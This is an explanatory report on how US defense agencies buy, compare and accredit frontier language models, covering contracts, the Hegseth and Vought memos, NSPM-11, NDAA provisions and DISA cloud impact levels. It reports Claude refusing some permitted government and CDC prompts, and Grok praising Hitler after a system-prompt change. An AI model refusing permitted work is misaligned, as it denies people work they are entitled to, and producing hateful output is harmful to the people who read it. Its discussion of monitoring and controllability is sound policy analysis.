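# How defense agencies evaluate, select and combine competing frontier language models

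## Who buys language models for the military, and what can outsiders know about it?

A large language model is a program that a company trains on huge amounts of text until it can answer questions, summarize documents and write prose or software in response to a typed instruction, called a prompt. A frontier model is one of the most capable available at a given time. Current ones include Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude, xAI's Grok and the OpenAI models behind ChatGPT. A model with access to other software can also act as an agent, which means it carries out a multi-step task without further instructions. A model's answers are fluent and often right, but it can give false ones in the same confident tone.

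American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the government. In 2025 the US Department of Defense began buying models from several competing companies at once. (A September 2025 executive order also calls it the Department of War; this report uses "the Pentagon" for both names.) Much of the unclassified use is paperwork. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports, for instance, that the military version of ChatGPT supports planning, policy, logistics and administration. On classified networks the models support intelligence and operations. A senior official said that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for its staff, had more than 2 million users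 in one week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026).

### From the model to the military system

A Pentagon user reaches a language model through several layers of other software. The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The file does not change once an agency has installed it, and an improved version is a new model that replaces the old one. Around the model, the vendor builds a product with a chat window, file storage and usually a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the user does not see. The product runs in the cloud, in data centers operated by a company such as Microsoft or Amazon Web Services. A larger military system may also call the model as one component among many, as does the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for command and control,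 battlefield awareness and intelligence.

These layers can change separately, as when Maven stayed in service while the model underneath it changed. In September 2026 Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that all the work on Maven had moved from Claude to other models months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

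Each layer needs its own test, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the next. Evaluators can test a model by giving it prompts that resemble real work and comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people. The district court in California described Pentagon evaluations of Claude in roughly those terms. Such a test would not have caught Grok's public praise of Adolf Hitler in mid-2025. In DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, blamed a change to the system prompt, which is part of the product rather than the model. Two products from one company can also behave differently. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention because the agency had the ordinary commercial version and not Claude Gov, which is for national security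 users.

A test of the cloud covers who can reach the data, regardless of what the model does with it. A test of the whole system measures whether people get their work done, and a system can do poorly on it even with a good model. One official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. The official complained mostly about missing integrations, since GenAI.mil was not connected to the official's inbox and had no interface through which other programs could call it.

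### Buyers and sellers

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) is the central buyer. It made the first large awards under its own contracting authority, announcing them on July 14, 2025 (CDAO, 2025), and it runs GenAI.mil. Its head originally reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense. In August 2025, the deputy secretary had the office report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes this as an effective demotion. Supporters argued that the move would shorten the path from research to use. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran CDAO's main predecessor, thought it signaled to the force that AI was not a priority.

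One result is that a single official, Michael, is now involved in several parts of the process. He oversees the buying office, negotiated with Anthropic over the terms of use, and wrote the memorandum that the Pentagon relied on when it excluded the company. Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026) reports that the Pentagon renamed CDAO in November 2026 and that existing programs and partnerships would continue. Nearly all the documents on buying models use the older name.

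The military also gets models through channels other than CDAO. The armed services have their own platforms, and in 2025 the joint commands and the Pentagon's central staff were already getting models through an Army workspace that runs on software from the company Ask Sage. The intelligence agencies choose separately, mostly out of public view. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and is part of the Pentagon, began deploying Anthropic's Mythos model around April 2026, according to news reports that the district court cited. Some weeks earlier, the president had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. It is therefore imprecise to say that "the Pentagon chose" a model without saying which office chose it and for which network.

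Among the sellers, model developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the models, cloud companies host them, and integrators, of which Palantir is the best known, build other companies' models into their own products. Some firms do more than one of these jobs. Google, for example, develops Gemini and also sells cloud services. The War Department's press release *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (May 1, 2026) lists eight companies. SpaceX, OpenAI, Google and the startup Reflection develop models. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle are there chiefly as cloud companies, and Nvidia is best known for its chips. SpaceX is on the list because it now includes xAI, whose Grok model reached GenAI.mil under the name Starshield AI.

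The developer may have no direct contract with the agency that uses its model. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and the partners, not the Pentagon, agreed to Anthropic's rules on use. A dispute over what a model may do can therefore involve the developer, its partner and the agency.

### The main dates

The litigation dates below come from the California ruling and from *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), a decision in a parallel case by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court. A supply chain risk designation is a legal finding that lets an agency exclude a company's products from its systems.

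- July 14, 2025: CDAO announces awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million.
- August 14, 2025: CDAO moves under the under secretary for research and engineering.
- December 2025: GenAI.mil opens, with Gemini as its first model.
- January 9, 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.
- February 27 to March 3, 2026: Anthropic keeps two limits on use; President Trump orders agencies to drop its products, and Hegseth designates it a supply chain risk.
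- May 1, 2026: The Pentagon announces agreements with eight companies for its classified networks.
- August 27, 2026: The California court rules the designation unlawful.
- August 31, 2026: ChatGPT and Grok join Gemini on GenAI.mil.
- September 25, 2026: The D.C. Circuit upholds the exclusion of Claude under a different statute.
- November 13, 2026: CDAO becomes the Super Intelligence Office.

### Three things that people call safety

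Officials, vendors and critics all talk about whether these models are safe, and they often mean different things.

In Pentagon announcements, "safe" usually means that the hosting is secure. CDAO describes the tools on GenAI.mil as "certified safe" for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive material below the level of secret. The certification covers the environment that stores and processes the data. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) likewise reports that the Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of "security testing". Secure hosting keeps outsiders away from the data, but it doesn't stop a model from inventing a source in an intelligence summary.

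Limits on permitted use are separate from a model's reliability. Customers agree to follow a vendor's usage policy, and Anthropic's prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The district court found that for Pentagon work the policy was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means, and that Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon was using the model.

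It also matters whether the model does what its operators intend, indicates when its answers are uncertain, resists manipulation and stays within its authority. Developers work on this behavior mainly through training. Behavior is the hardest of the three to certify because the same model may behave well on one task and badly on the next, and the risk grows when it acts as an agent with little supervision.

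Contractual and trained restrictions can be hard to tell apart, because a model's refusal looks to the user much like a ban. The two courts that heard Anthropic's cases emphasized different sides of this. The California judge stressed that the Pentagon's usage policy existed only on paper. The D.C. Circuit stressed that Anthropic "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these had stopped the model from doing tasks for government users more than once. Both descriptions can be accurate, since the first is about a contract and the second about training. Monitoring software doesn't fit neatly into either category. On the commercial version of Claude, it can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. On Claude Gov, it only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see.

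### How far to trust the public evidence

The best public evidence consists of signed directives, court records and official releases. These are good evidence of what officials decided and when, but much weaker evidence that their stated reasons were sound. For example, in a memorandum of March 2, 2026, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation. The government backed away from that claim in court, and by August nobody disputed that the company had no access to a model once the Pentagon had installed it.

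Litigation has been unusually informative because it made public emails and internal memoranda that the Pentagon had not planned to publish. But a court record is only as reliable as what the parties submit. The account of how the Pentagon tests Claude comes from Anthropic's sworn statements, which the government did not rebut. The account of the NSA and Mythos comes from newspapers.

Press releases reliably give names and dates but little else. The May 1 release referred to "agreements" with the companies it named, but a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (2026) that only some were on contract and that others were still settling details. The Pentagon cited 1.3 million users and tens of millions of prompts in five months as a sign of success. Those figures show that people are trying the tools, but not whether the answers were any good.

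Remarks by named officials come next. They carry some weight because the speaker is accountable for them, but the speaker usually has a stake. Michael said in September that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models, that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better", and that they found Grok "way faster than both". He did not specify a task, the number of users or a measure of quality, and he was defending a decision by his own department. His remarks show what he had heard, or wanted others to hear, but they are nearly worthless as a comparison of models.

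Anonymous briefings are the weakest evidence, though they sometimes include what releases leave out. The official who complained to Vincent about GenAI.mil also said that it offered no way to build agents. But the platform had hundreds of thousands of agents according to the May release, and in July a Pentagon team was teaching sailors to build them. Perhaps "agent" covers very different things, or perhaps the official had narrower access than other people. Outsiders can't check either explanation without knowing the official's name or unit.

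Evidence about one network also does not apply to another. GenAI.mil and the classified systems have different suppliers, installation methods and security levels, so a complaint about the GenAI.mil portal is not evidence about Maven.

Above all, outsiders lack test scores. In August 2025 reporters asked CDAO whether and how it had vetted the four companies' models before making the awards. A defense official replied that the office was "exercising risk management practices" and would assess risks during the prototype work, but declined to say more. Shanahan told DefenseScoop that this reply was a missed opportunity, and that in his time he had talked publicly about testing without revealing anything sensitive. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed list of a model's failures would help an adversary, but it is harder to justify hiding whether a test exists or how it generally works.

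The contract texts and source-selection records, in which officials explain how they compared the candidates and why they chose the winners, are not public either. In a letter of July 6, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) asked Hegseth for the full terms of the agreements with all eight companies, the criteria for choosing them, an explanation of how the Pentagon matches models to tasks, and any internal tests comparing the accuracy of different providers' models. She singled out Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public. Outsiders can try OpenAI's or Google's commercial products and guess at how the military versions perform, but they could not do this with Reflection.

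Public information has recently become scarcer. *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reported in late November that, after the renaming, CDAO's website stopped listing any officials except its head and his deputy, and spokespersons would not confirm who was running the Maven program.

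## How are companies chosen, and by what written criteria?

In an ordinary federal purchase, an agency publishes a solicitation, which states what it wants and how it will score offers. Officials score the offers, record their reasons, and may have to defend the result if a losing company protests. The Pentagon started buying frontier models through a looser process and has published no scores. Outsiders can still study the criteria that officials and Congress have set out since December 2025 in a budget-office memo, a statute, a strategy memo and a presidential memorandum.

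### How an other transaction agreement works

The looser route is the other transaction agreement, named for its legal definition as a transaction other than a procurement contract, grant or cooperative agreement. Under section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, the Pentagon may use one for a prototype project, which can be a pilot or a new military use of a commercial product. An office typically describes a problem, invites short papers or demonstrations, and negotiates milestones and payments directly with the companies it likes.

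Most procurement law does not apply to the agreement because it is not legally a procurement contract. The agreement is exempt from the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government buying. It is also exempt from the statutory requirement for full and open competition, the federal cost accounting standards and the usual rules on who owns inventions. Losing companies also have less recourse. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, normally hears complaints about unfair awards, but for these agreements it generally considers only whether the agency was entitled to use one.

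The Pentagon must still use competitive procedures as far as practicable. As a rule, either a company that does little conventional defense work must play a significant part, or the private side must pay at least a third of the cost. A successful prototype can lead to a production contract without a new competition, but only if the Pentagon used competitive procedures for the original award.

The exemptions help the Pentagon reach commercial firms, including most AI developers, that would not rebuild their accounting for one customer, but they leave a thin public record. A related method is the commercial solutions opening, in which an office publishes a broad call and chooses among the companies' pitches. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, from the law firm Holland & Knight, advised defense contractors to plan for greater reliance on both methods.

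### The July 2025 awards

When CDAO announced its awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, it gave each a ceiling of $200 million to develop agent workflows for a range of missions. It cited its own "organic acquisition authority" but did not name the type of contract. The Pentagon's notice of OpenAI's award, published a month earlier, identified it as a prototype other transaction agreement. According to the notice, the Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI at the start, about 1% of the ceiling.

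CDAO's announcement contains no list of bidders, evaluation factors or scores. It describes the four as leading American frontier companies, which is a reasonable basis for a shortlist but gives no information about how their models performed on military work. Khlaaf, the safety engineer, told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than the time the office spent on these contracts. She also pointed out that the Pentagon had recently halved its office for operational testing. An award can reasonably come before most of the testing, because a prototype agreement is partly a way to find out whether something works, but this justification is weaker once a model goes to hundreds of thousands of people.

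The Pentagon has published calls for products related to language models, but there is no comparable public record of how it picked the models themselves. On February 19, 2026, CDAO and the Army asked for commercial AI coding tools, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. In March, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's Silicon Valley office, used a commercial solutions opening to seek software for testing vendors' models against set benchmarks, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

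### The May 2026 agreements

The agreements for classified networks came with even less detail. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that the morning's press release named seven companies, and that the office of the Pentagon's chief technology officer added Oracle in a social media post a few hours later. The announcements gave no prices or availability dates for the models. SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) says it was unclear which products the deals covered. Nvidia, for instance, offers development tools and has released its own language models.

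The Pentagon seems to have negotiated with each company separately and announced each deal once the company accepted the terms. A company was added in the afternoon, which would be unusual in a contest with a common closing date. Warren asked whether all eight companies had agreed to identical language and whether the Pentagon had negotiated with others without reaching a deal. The answers would settle the matter. If no one else was turned away, the list may simply consist of the companies that were willing to accept the terms.

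Reflection's selection is the hardest of the eight to explain by quality. Former Google DeepMind researchers founded the company in 2024, and it had raised $2 billion, but at the time of the May 1 agreement it had neither released a model nor announced a commercial product. Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reports that it released its first open model, Beam, five and a half months later, on October 16. Judging by the companies' own published scores, Beam trails the best Chinese models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests how well agents complete command-line tasks.

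Pentagon officials may have seen an early version in private. But the reason Michael gave on CNBC was that, after its experience with Anthropic, the department wanted "diversity of supply", including open-source models, which he called a new effort. Anyone can download the weights of an open model, so an agency that has them does not depend on the developer to keep the service running. Reflection fits that aim well, even without a public track record.

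### The January 2026 strategy memo

By then the Pentagon already had written criteria for choosing models. On January 9, the Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy, a six-page memorandum in which Hegseth named two "primary" procurement criteria. One is that vendors' latest models can be "deployed within 30 days of public release". The other is "model objectivity", for which he gave CDAO 90 days to establish benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers). He did not assign weights to the two criteria, and he did not include price or accuracy on military tasks as a primary criterion.

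The 30-day rule is a proxy for capability, based on the assumption that newer models are better. That is usually true of general ability, and Hegseth had reason to complain about staff working with models that were "months or years old". The assumption is less reliable for a particular job, because a new release can do worse on one task or break software that a unit built around the old version.

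Compliance with the rule is also hard to measure. The count of days could end when a model reaches an unclassified portal or only when it reaches a top secret network. "Public release" leaves out a model that the developer gives only to selected customers, which was how the NSA got Mythos. The government is also responsible for part of any delay, because each product needs security approval. ChatGPT went through months of security testing before it joined GenAI.mil, which suggests that a new vendor, at least, can take far longer than 30 days. The Pentagon has not published figures on how quickly it installs updates.

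Hegseth also told CDAO to set up metrics for usage and "mission impact", and wrote that future funding decisions would depend mainly on them. Usage is easy to count but is weak evidence of which model is best. Gemini was the only model on GenAI.mil for the first eight months, so the early numbers measured demand for the portal rather than a preference among vendors. Mission impact would be much more informative if it meant, say, the hours a logistics planner saves after subtracting time spent correcting the model's errors. The memo does not define mission impact, and officials have so far publicized only usage figures.

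The order for an "any lawful use" clause is a gate, meaning a minimum standard that a company must meet however good its model is. Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to put standard language into every contract for AI services. Inside Government Contracts (2026) noted in February that the wording was not yet public. According to Warren's letter, the May agreements allow all "lawful operational use". Anthropic's refusal of such terms led to its exclusion.

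In the memo's most quoted sentence, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Among AI researchers, alignment means that a model pursues what its developers and users intend, but officials also use the word for agreement among offices. The sentence comes in a passage about deployment speed, so he may have been telling staff either to accept some unreliable model behavior in return for speed or not to wait for everyone to sign off.

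The practical effect may not differ much, because the memo also lists test and evaluation among its "blockers" and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. The legal commentary *Governance as a “Blocker”* argues that this turns oversight from a baseline into a negotiable exception, and that "any lawful use" language shifts responsibility for managing risk from the vendor to the government. Hegseth argues that delay is also a risk, since rivals are fielding AI and American staff lose whatever a better model would have given them. His argument is persuasive for drafting and summarizing, where a person can easily catch a bad answer, but weaker for battle management, where the memo demands the same speed.

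### Objectivity and "unbiased AI"

Hegseth mostly described what objectivity rules out. He said the Pentagon must not use models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with "objectively truthful responses". Evaluators can turn part of this into a benchmark. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) suggests testing a model with pairs of prompts on political topics. An evaluator could ask for the best case for a tax cut and then the best case against it, and compare the two answers for length, tone and refusals. Evaluators can also test accuracy with questions that have known answers, and check whether the model admits when a question has no settled answer.

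Much military work offers no such pairs. Mark Dalton, the R Street Institute's policy director for technology, asked in the institute's *Tech leader* what objectivity means "when assessing adversary intentions or recommending targeting priorities". He accepted that military AI needs to be factually accurate, but thought the memo mixed that need with "political positioning". He also called the 90-day deadline unrealistic. Evaluators can eventually check a forecast about an adversary against what happened, but a targeting priority has no neutral answer because it depends partly on what the commander values.

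The deadline for objectivity benchmarks was April 9, 2026, and eight months later none appear to be public. CDAO may be using some internally. If so, vendors outside the process can't prepare for them, and Congress can't tell whether they measure truthfulness or political agreement. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* still described objectivity as a primary criterion in October 2026. GAO also found that CDAO's work on responsible AI faced staff shortages and coordination problems, which might partly explain the lack of public benchmarks.

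The closest thing to a published standard is memo M-26-04 from Vought, who directs the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. The memo implements a July 2025 executive order against "woke AI" and sets two principles for any language model an agency buys. "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it should not slant its answers, and that its developer should not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

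At a minimum, a vendor must supply its acceptable use policy, user guides, a way for users to report bad answers, and a model card or something similar. A model card is the developer's summary of how it trained a model, what risks it found and how the model scored on tests. An agency can ask for more, including system prompts, content filters and bias test results. Officials can easily check whether these documents exist, but the documents only help them judge whether the model is truthful. In a footnote, Vought allows agencies to use the same disclosures to compare competing offers as well as to check compliance, provided that the solicitation lists the relevant factors.

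M-26-04 exempts national security systems, although Vought encouraged agencies to apply the memo to those systems where practicable. Under federal law, they include classified, intelligence and command-and-control systems but not routine administrative ones. So the memo probably covers an office chatbot on GenAI.mil but not the same company's model on a classified network. For exempt systems, Vought referred agencies to existing guidance such as the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI. A month later, Hegseth ordered CDAO to bring all such guidance into line with his own memo.

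Vought acknowledged that an agency that gets a model through an integrator's product may learn only what the developer is willing to share, which complicates the requirement.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their buying procedures. The Department of Energy (2026) issued instructions on May 8. The Pentagon's guidance is dated October 20, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurement* (Harper, 2026). John Tenaglia, the official in charge of contracting policy, sent acquisition leaders three templates: a form for choosing how much information to demand, text for solicitations, and text for contracts. He said compliance was mandatory but let each component adapt the wording to the risk of the purchase. The templates let officials ask vendors about objectivity but don't include a common score for comparing the replies.

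Civilian buyers were meanwhile moving in the opposite direction. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, made its own AI clause mandatory on October 19, the day before Tenaglia signed. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA had removed most references to "unbiased AI principles" and asked instead for "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, said the changes showed that the original requirement was technically and contractually unworkable. GSA kept a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director found unclear. An earlier revision had also dropped a demand that models produce outputs for "all lawful purposes", according to EPIC (2026), a privacy group that had objected to the first draft.

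### NSPM-11 and the four required properties

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a broader set of criteria for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other national security offices. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires that the AI systems they adopt be designed to have four properties, which it defines as follows:

- Reliability: the system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
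- Robustness: it maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside its intended operating conditions.
- Steerability: people can shape its "internal behavior" so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
- Controllability: people can monitor its operation and results and take corrective action as needed.

These are sensible engineering terms, and they come closer than anything in the January memo to addressing whether a model works, but none of them is yet a test. Someone has to write the requirement that "as required" refers to, for instance that a model summarizing intelligence reports may invent a source in no more than one summary out of 10,000. Testing robustness requires a list of disturbances and a limit on how far performance may drop. Steerability is the hardest to verify, because a model can follow instructions throughout a test without any lasting change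 in its internal behavior.

The memorandum replaced a Biden-era one under which a civilian standards body tested frontier models for the government, with the companies' voluntary cooperation. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations describes the new approach as bringing testing in-house and making assurance a contract term. If that happens, and contracts state what counts as failure, a vendor whose model fails would be in breach, which would give the government more leverage than a voluntary test.

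Trump also set conditions for the seller. Agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable a system they depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Because of this requirement and the 30-day rule, officials have to judge a steady stream of updates quickly. If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law allows, including its work as a subcontractor, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

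Trump ordered the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to revise their procurement processes within 120 days, by October 3, for "rapid onboarding of the most advanced AI models from multiple vendors". He set no minimum number of vendors and did not define "most advanced". A policy for governing AI in national security systems was due in 90 days, on September 3. The NSA's director and the director of national intelligence were to supply standard methods for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), which checks that a system works as specified and suits its purpose, by October 3.

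Neither the revised procurement processes nor the testing methods appear to be public as of early December. The agencies may still have met the deadline, because Trump did not require them to publish the procurement changes, and two White House officials were to review the testing methods before publication "where appropriate". Some may be classified. Companies hoping to sell a model can read how the four properties are defined, but not what standard a model must meet to pass.

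### What Congress requires

Congress had already ordered a common way of assessing models, on a slower schedule. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual defense authorization act that became law on December 18, 2025, requires the defense secretary to set up a cross-functional team for assessing AI models. The team's framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, requirements for documentation and security, and compliance with ethical principles. The team must also match the depth of each assessment to the risk of the use, and write guidelines for models that the Pentagon is only considering.

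The enacted text gives the Pentagon deadlines of June 1, 2026 for creating the team, June 1, 2027 for the framework, and January 1, 2028 for assessing every "major" AI system. A major system has at least 500 users a year, supports military operations or ordinary departmental work, and is tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. GenAI.mil very probably qualifies. It is unclear whether the Pentagon created the team on time, since the law requires it to brief only the congressional defense committees.

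This is the most complete set of written criteria, and the Barrier Removal Board cannot waive it because it is statutory. It has two weaknesses. If the Pentagon keeps to its 30-day rule, it will have replaced its current models several times before the framework exists. The head of CDAO leads the team, so the office that buys the models will also design their assessment, though the team includes members from the armed services and other offices.

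The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* explains that section 1532 of the act also bars the Pentagon from using AI from the Chinese company DeepSeek, or from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea more generally. The secretary of defense can waive the ban case by case for purposes such as research and counterterrorism. The ban also covers open models, so American developers such as Reflection face less competition to supply open models to the Pentagon.

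### The criteria side by side

Results in the table are those publicly known in early December 2026.

| Source | Wording or requirement | Measurable? | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of War, January 2026 | Latest models "deployed within 30 days of public release" | Yes, once officials specify the network and what counts as a release | No published record of update times |
| Same memo | "Benchmarks for model objectivity" | Partly, for factual and political questions | Due April 9; none public |
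| Same memo | "Any lawful use" language in AI contracts | Yes: the clause is there or it isn't | Due July 8; May agreements allow "lawful operational use", but the texts are unpublished |
| Same memo | "Usage and mission impact metrics" to guide funding | Usage yes; impact undefined | Counts of users, prompts and agents only |
| Vought, December 2025 | "Truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" | Documents yes; the principles only partly | Pentagon templates dated October 20 |
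| White House, June 2026 | "Reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" | Only with a stated task and pass mark | Testing methods due October 3; none public |
| Same memorandum | "Most advanced AI models from multiple vendors" | Number of vendors yes; "most advanced" undefined | Eight companies announced before the order; revised procurement process due October 3, not public |
| Same memorandum | No company able to disable or secretly alter a system | Yes, by technical inspection and contract terms | No published compliance checks |
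| U.S. Congress, section 1533 | Standard framework for assessing models | Depends on the framework | Team due June 1, 2026, status unclear; framework due June 1, 2027 |
| Congressional Research Service, on section 1532 | No AI from DeepSeek or four named countries | Yes | In law, with case-by-case waivers |

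## What must a model pass before it may handle sensitive or secret data?

Before a company's model can handle military data, even under a signed agreement, officials must accept the security risk of the cloud service that hosts it, and then the risk of each system that uses it. This process, often called accreditation, is older than language models and applies to a chatbot much as it does to an email service. It affects selection because staff cannot use a model until the process is complete, however good the model is.

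The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the Pentagon's shared networks, sets the rules. Its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) is the fullest public description of them. Some details may have changed, because DISA issued a newer edition in December 2025, according to *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), a page by Knox Systems, which sells pre-approved hosting.

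### The steps

The process starts with a civilian program, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which gives agencies one standard way to assess, authorize and monitor cloud services, as GSA's *Cloud Security* explains. The vendor documents how its service meets a list of controls, which are safeguards such as requiring two proofs of identity at login. An accredited outside firm tests the service and writes a report. In the version of the program that DISA describes, either a joint board or a single agency then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is, the service receives an authorization at a set baseline. Only the moderate and high baselines matter to the Pentagon, and the high one has more controls.

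The Pentagon then adds requirements of its own, depending on how sensitive the data is. It grades sensitivity by Impact Level:

| Impact Level | Data | Civilian baseline | Vendor staff who may have access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public, or unclassified and of low sensitivity | Moderate | Anyone, including foreigners |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information | Moderate, plus military controls | US citizens, nationals and other "U.S. persons", such as permanent residents |
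| 5 | Controlled information that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | High, plus military controls | Same as level 4 |
| 6 | Classified information up to secret | High, plus military controls and rules for classified data | US citizens only |

The numbering has gaps because DISA merged levels 1 and 3 into levels 2 and 4 without renumbering the rest, as FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide* reported.

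From level 4 upward, a commercial service needs a provisional authorization from DISA, and a Pentagon office has to sponsor the application. DISA's assessors write an overall judgment of the risk based on the existing FedRAMP file, the outside firm's tests of the military controls, and the vendor's proprietary documents. DISA's authorizing official then approves or rejects the service on behalf of the Pentagon's chief information officer. Approved services go into a catalog from which Pentagon offices can choose.

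The approval covers one service, not the whole company. For example, Google Cloud's *U.S. Department of Defense (DoD) Provisional Authorization* lists specific cloud products at level 5 but Workspace, Google's office software, at level 4.

DISA's authorization is provisional because nobody has yet accepted the risk of a particular use. The authorizing official of the office that owns the system, such as a logistics command, makes that decision. The official reviews DISA's authorization and the evidence behind it, along with the office's own assessment of what it controls, such as user accounts, settings and any software it has built on top. The official may require extra safeguards before accepting the remaining risk and signing an authorization to operate (ATO), which allows the system to go into use.

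Under reciprocity, one office accepts another's approval instead of repeating the work. At level 2, the Pentagon accepts a FedRAMP authorization outright. At higher levels, it reuses the evidence but makes its own decision, partly because a civilian agency may have accepted risks that the military should not. Inside the Pentagon, an ATO from one component's official is valid only within that component, while any component can rely on an "enterprise" ATO. Without an enterprise ATO, a portal for 3 million people would be impractical, because each armed service would have to authorize it separately.

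One approval can also count toward another. A company that runs its software on an approved cloud inherits the cloud's compliance, so only what the company adds needs to be assessed. AWS advertises that its provisional authorization shortens the time a military customer needs to approve a system on its cloud.

Under ordinary procurement rules, a cloud company must have a provisional authorization before it wins a contract, unless the chief information officer waives the requirement or the service will run privately in government facilities. Other transaction agreements are exempt from most procurement rules, which may help explain how the Pentagon announced deals with xAI and OpenAI months before their products were ready.

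Level 6 is particularly hard for newcomers. A vendor can't get the authorization unless its data centers have a security clearance, and it can't get the clearance without a classified contract. Companies that already host classified work have both the clearance and a contract, but a newcomer must find a sponsor willing to sign a contract first or put its product inside another company's approved environment.

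### The undefined Impact Level 7

In May 2026 the War Department announced that eight companies would deploy their products at "Impact Level 6 (IL6) and Impact Level 7 (IL7)". DISA's guide has no level 7. It covers data up to secret, and other policies cover anything higher. According to the guide, the intelligence community offers approved cloud services for data above secret. Knox Systems says the December 2025 edition has the same four levels.

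Journalists have interpreted the term "level 7" differently. Breaking Defense called it "a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", while the German broadcaster DW wrote that levels 6 and 7 both handle information up to secret. The first reading is more plausible, since level 6 already covers secret data and a separate level would have no purpose unless it covered more highly classified data. But outsiders have no published standard for checking claims that a model is approved for level 7.

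It is also unclear how far the approvals had gone in May. Breaking Defense reported that the companies' AIs were "now approved" for both levels. The War Department said only that the companies "will provide resources to deploy" there, and did not mention a provisional authorization or an ATO. An agreement could come well before either.

### What the assessors examine

Assessors look closely at who can reach the data. DISA wants the military customer to control the keys that decrypt stored data. The cloud company's staff then can't easily read the data, and the customer can make it permanently unreadable by destroying the keys. If a vendor's own service manages the keys, the NSA has to evaluate that service, which takes at least three months. Encrypting stored data protects saved chats and files, but a model can work only on readable text, so the machine running it must also be secure.

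Military users log in with a physical card or token, and the vendor's administrators also need strong credentials. These controls come from a standard federal catalog, which also covers audit logs, the records of who did what on a system. Vendors scan for vulnerabilities every month, and an outside assessor reassesses the system every year.

Isolation requirements become stricter as the data becomes more sensitive. At levels 4 and 5, assessors check that the vendor's internet connection can't become a back door into the military network, and that the service would still work if the Pentagon cut itself off from the internet during a conflict. At level 6, the whole infrastructure must be dedicated and separate from the vendor's other systems. A defense official told Tucker that engineers had built the military version of ChatGPT in an environment separate from the commercial one. According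 to Fortune (2026), data stays inside that environment and is not used to train OpenAI's models.

The vendor's staff must also pass background investigations, which are more thorough at higher levels. For level 6, at least five of them must have passed the most thorough kind so that they can attend higher-level meetings with the government.

None of these checks covers what a model writes. DISA's guide has chapters on data protection, staff, network architecture and incident response, but none on AI. Before approving a service at level 4 or 5, DISA's official also considers a separate list of factors, including login methods, data center locations and reliance on the internet. The accuracy of the software's output is not on the list, although DISA says the list may be incomplete.

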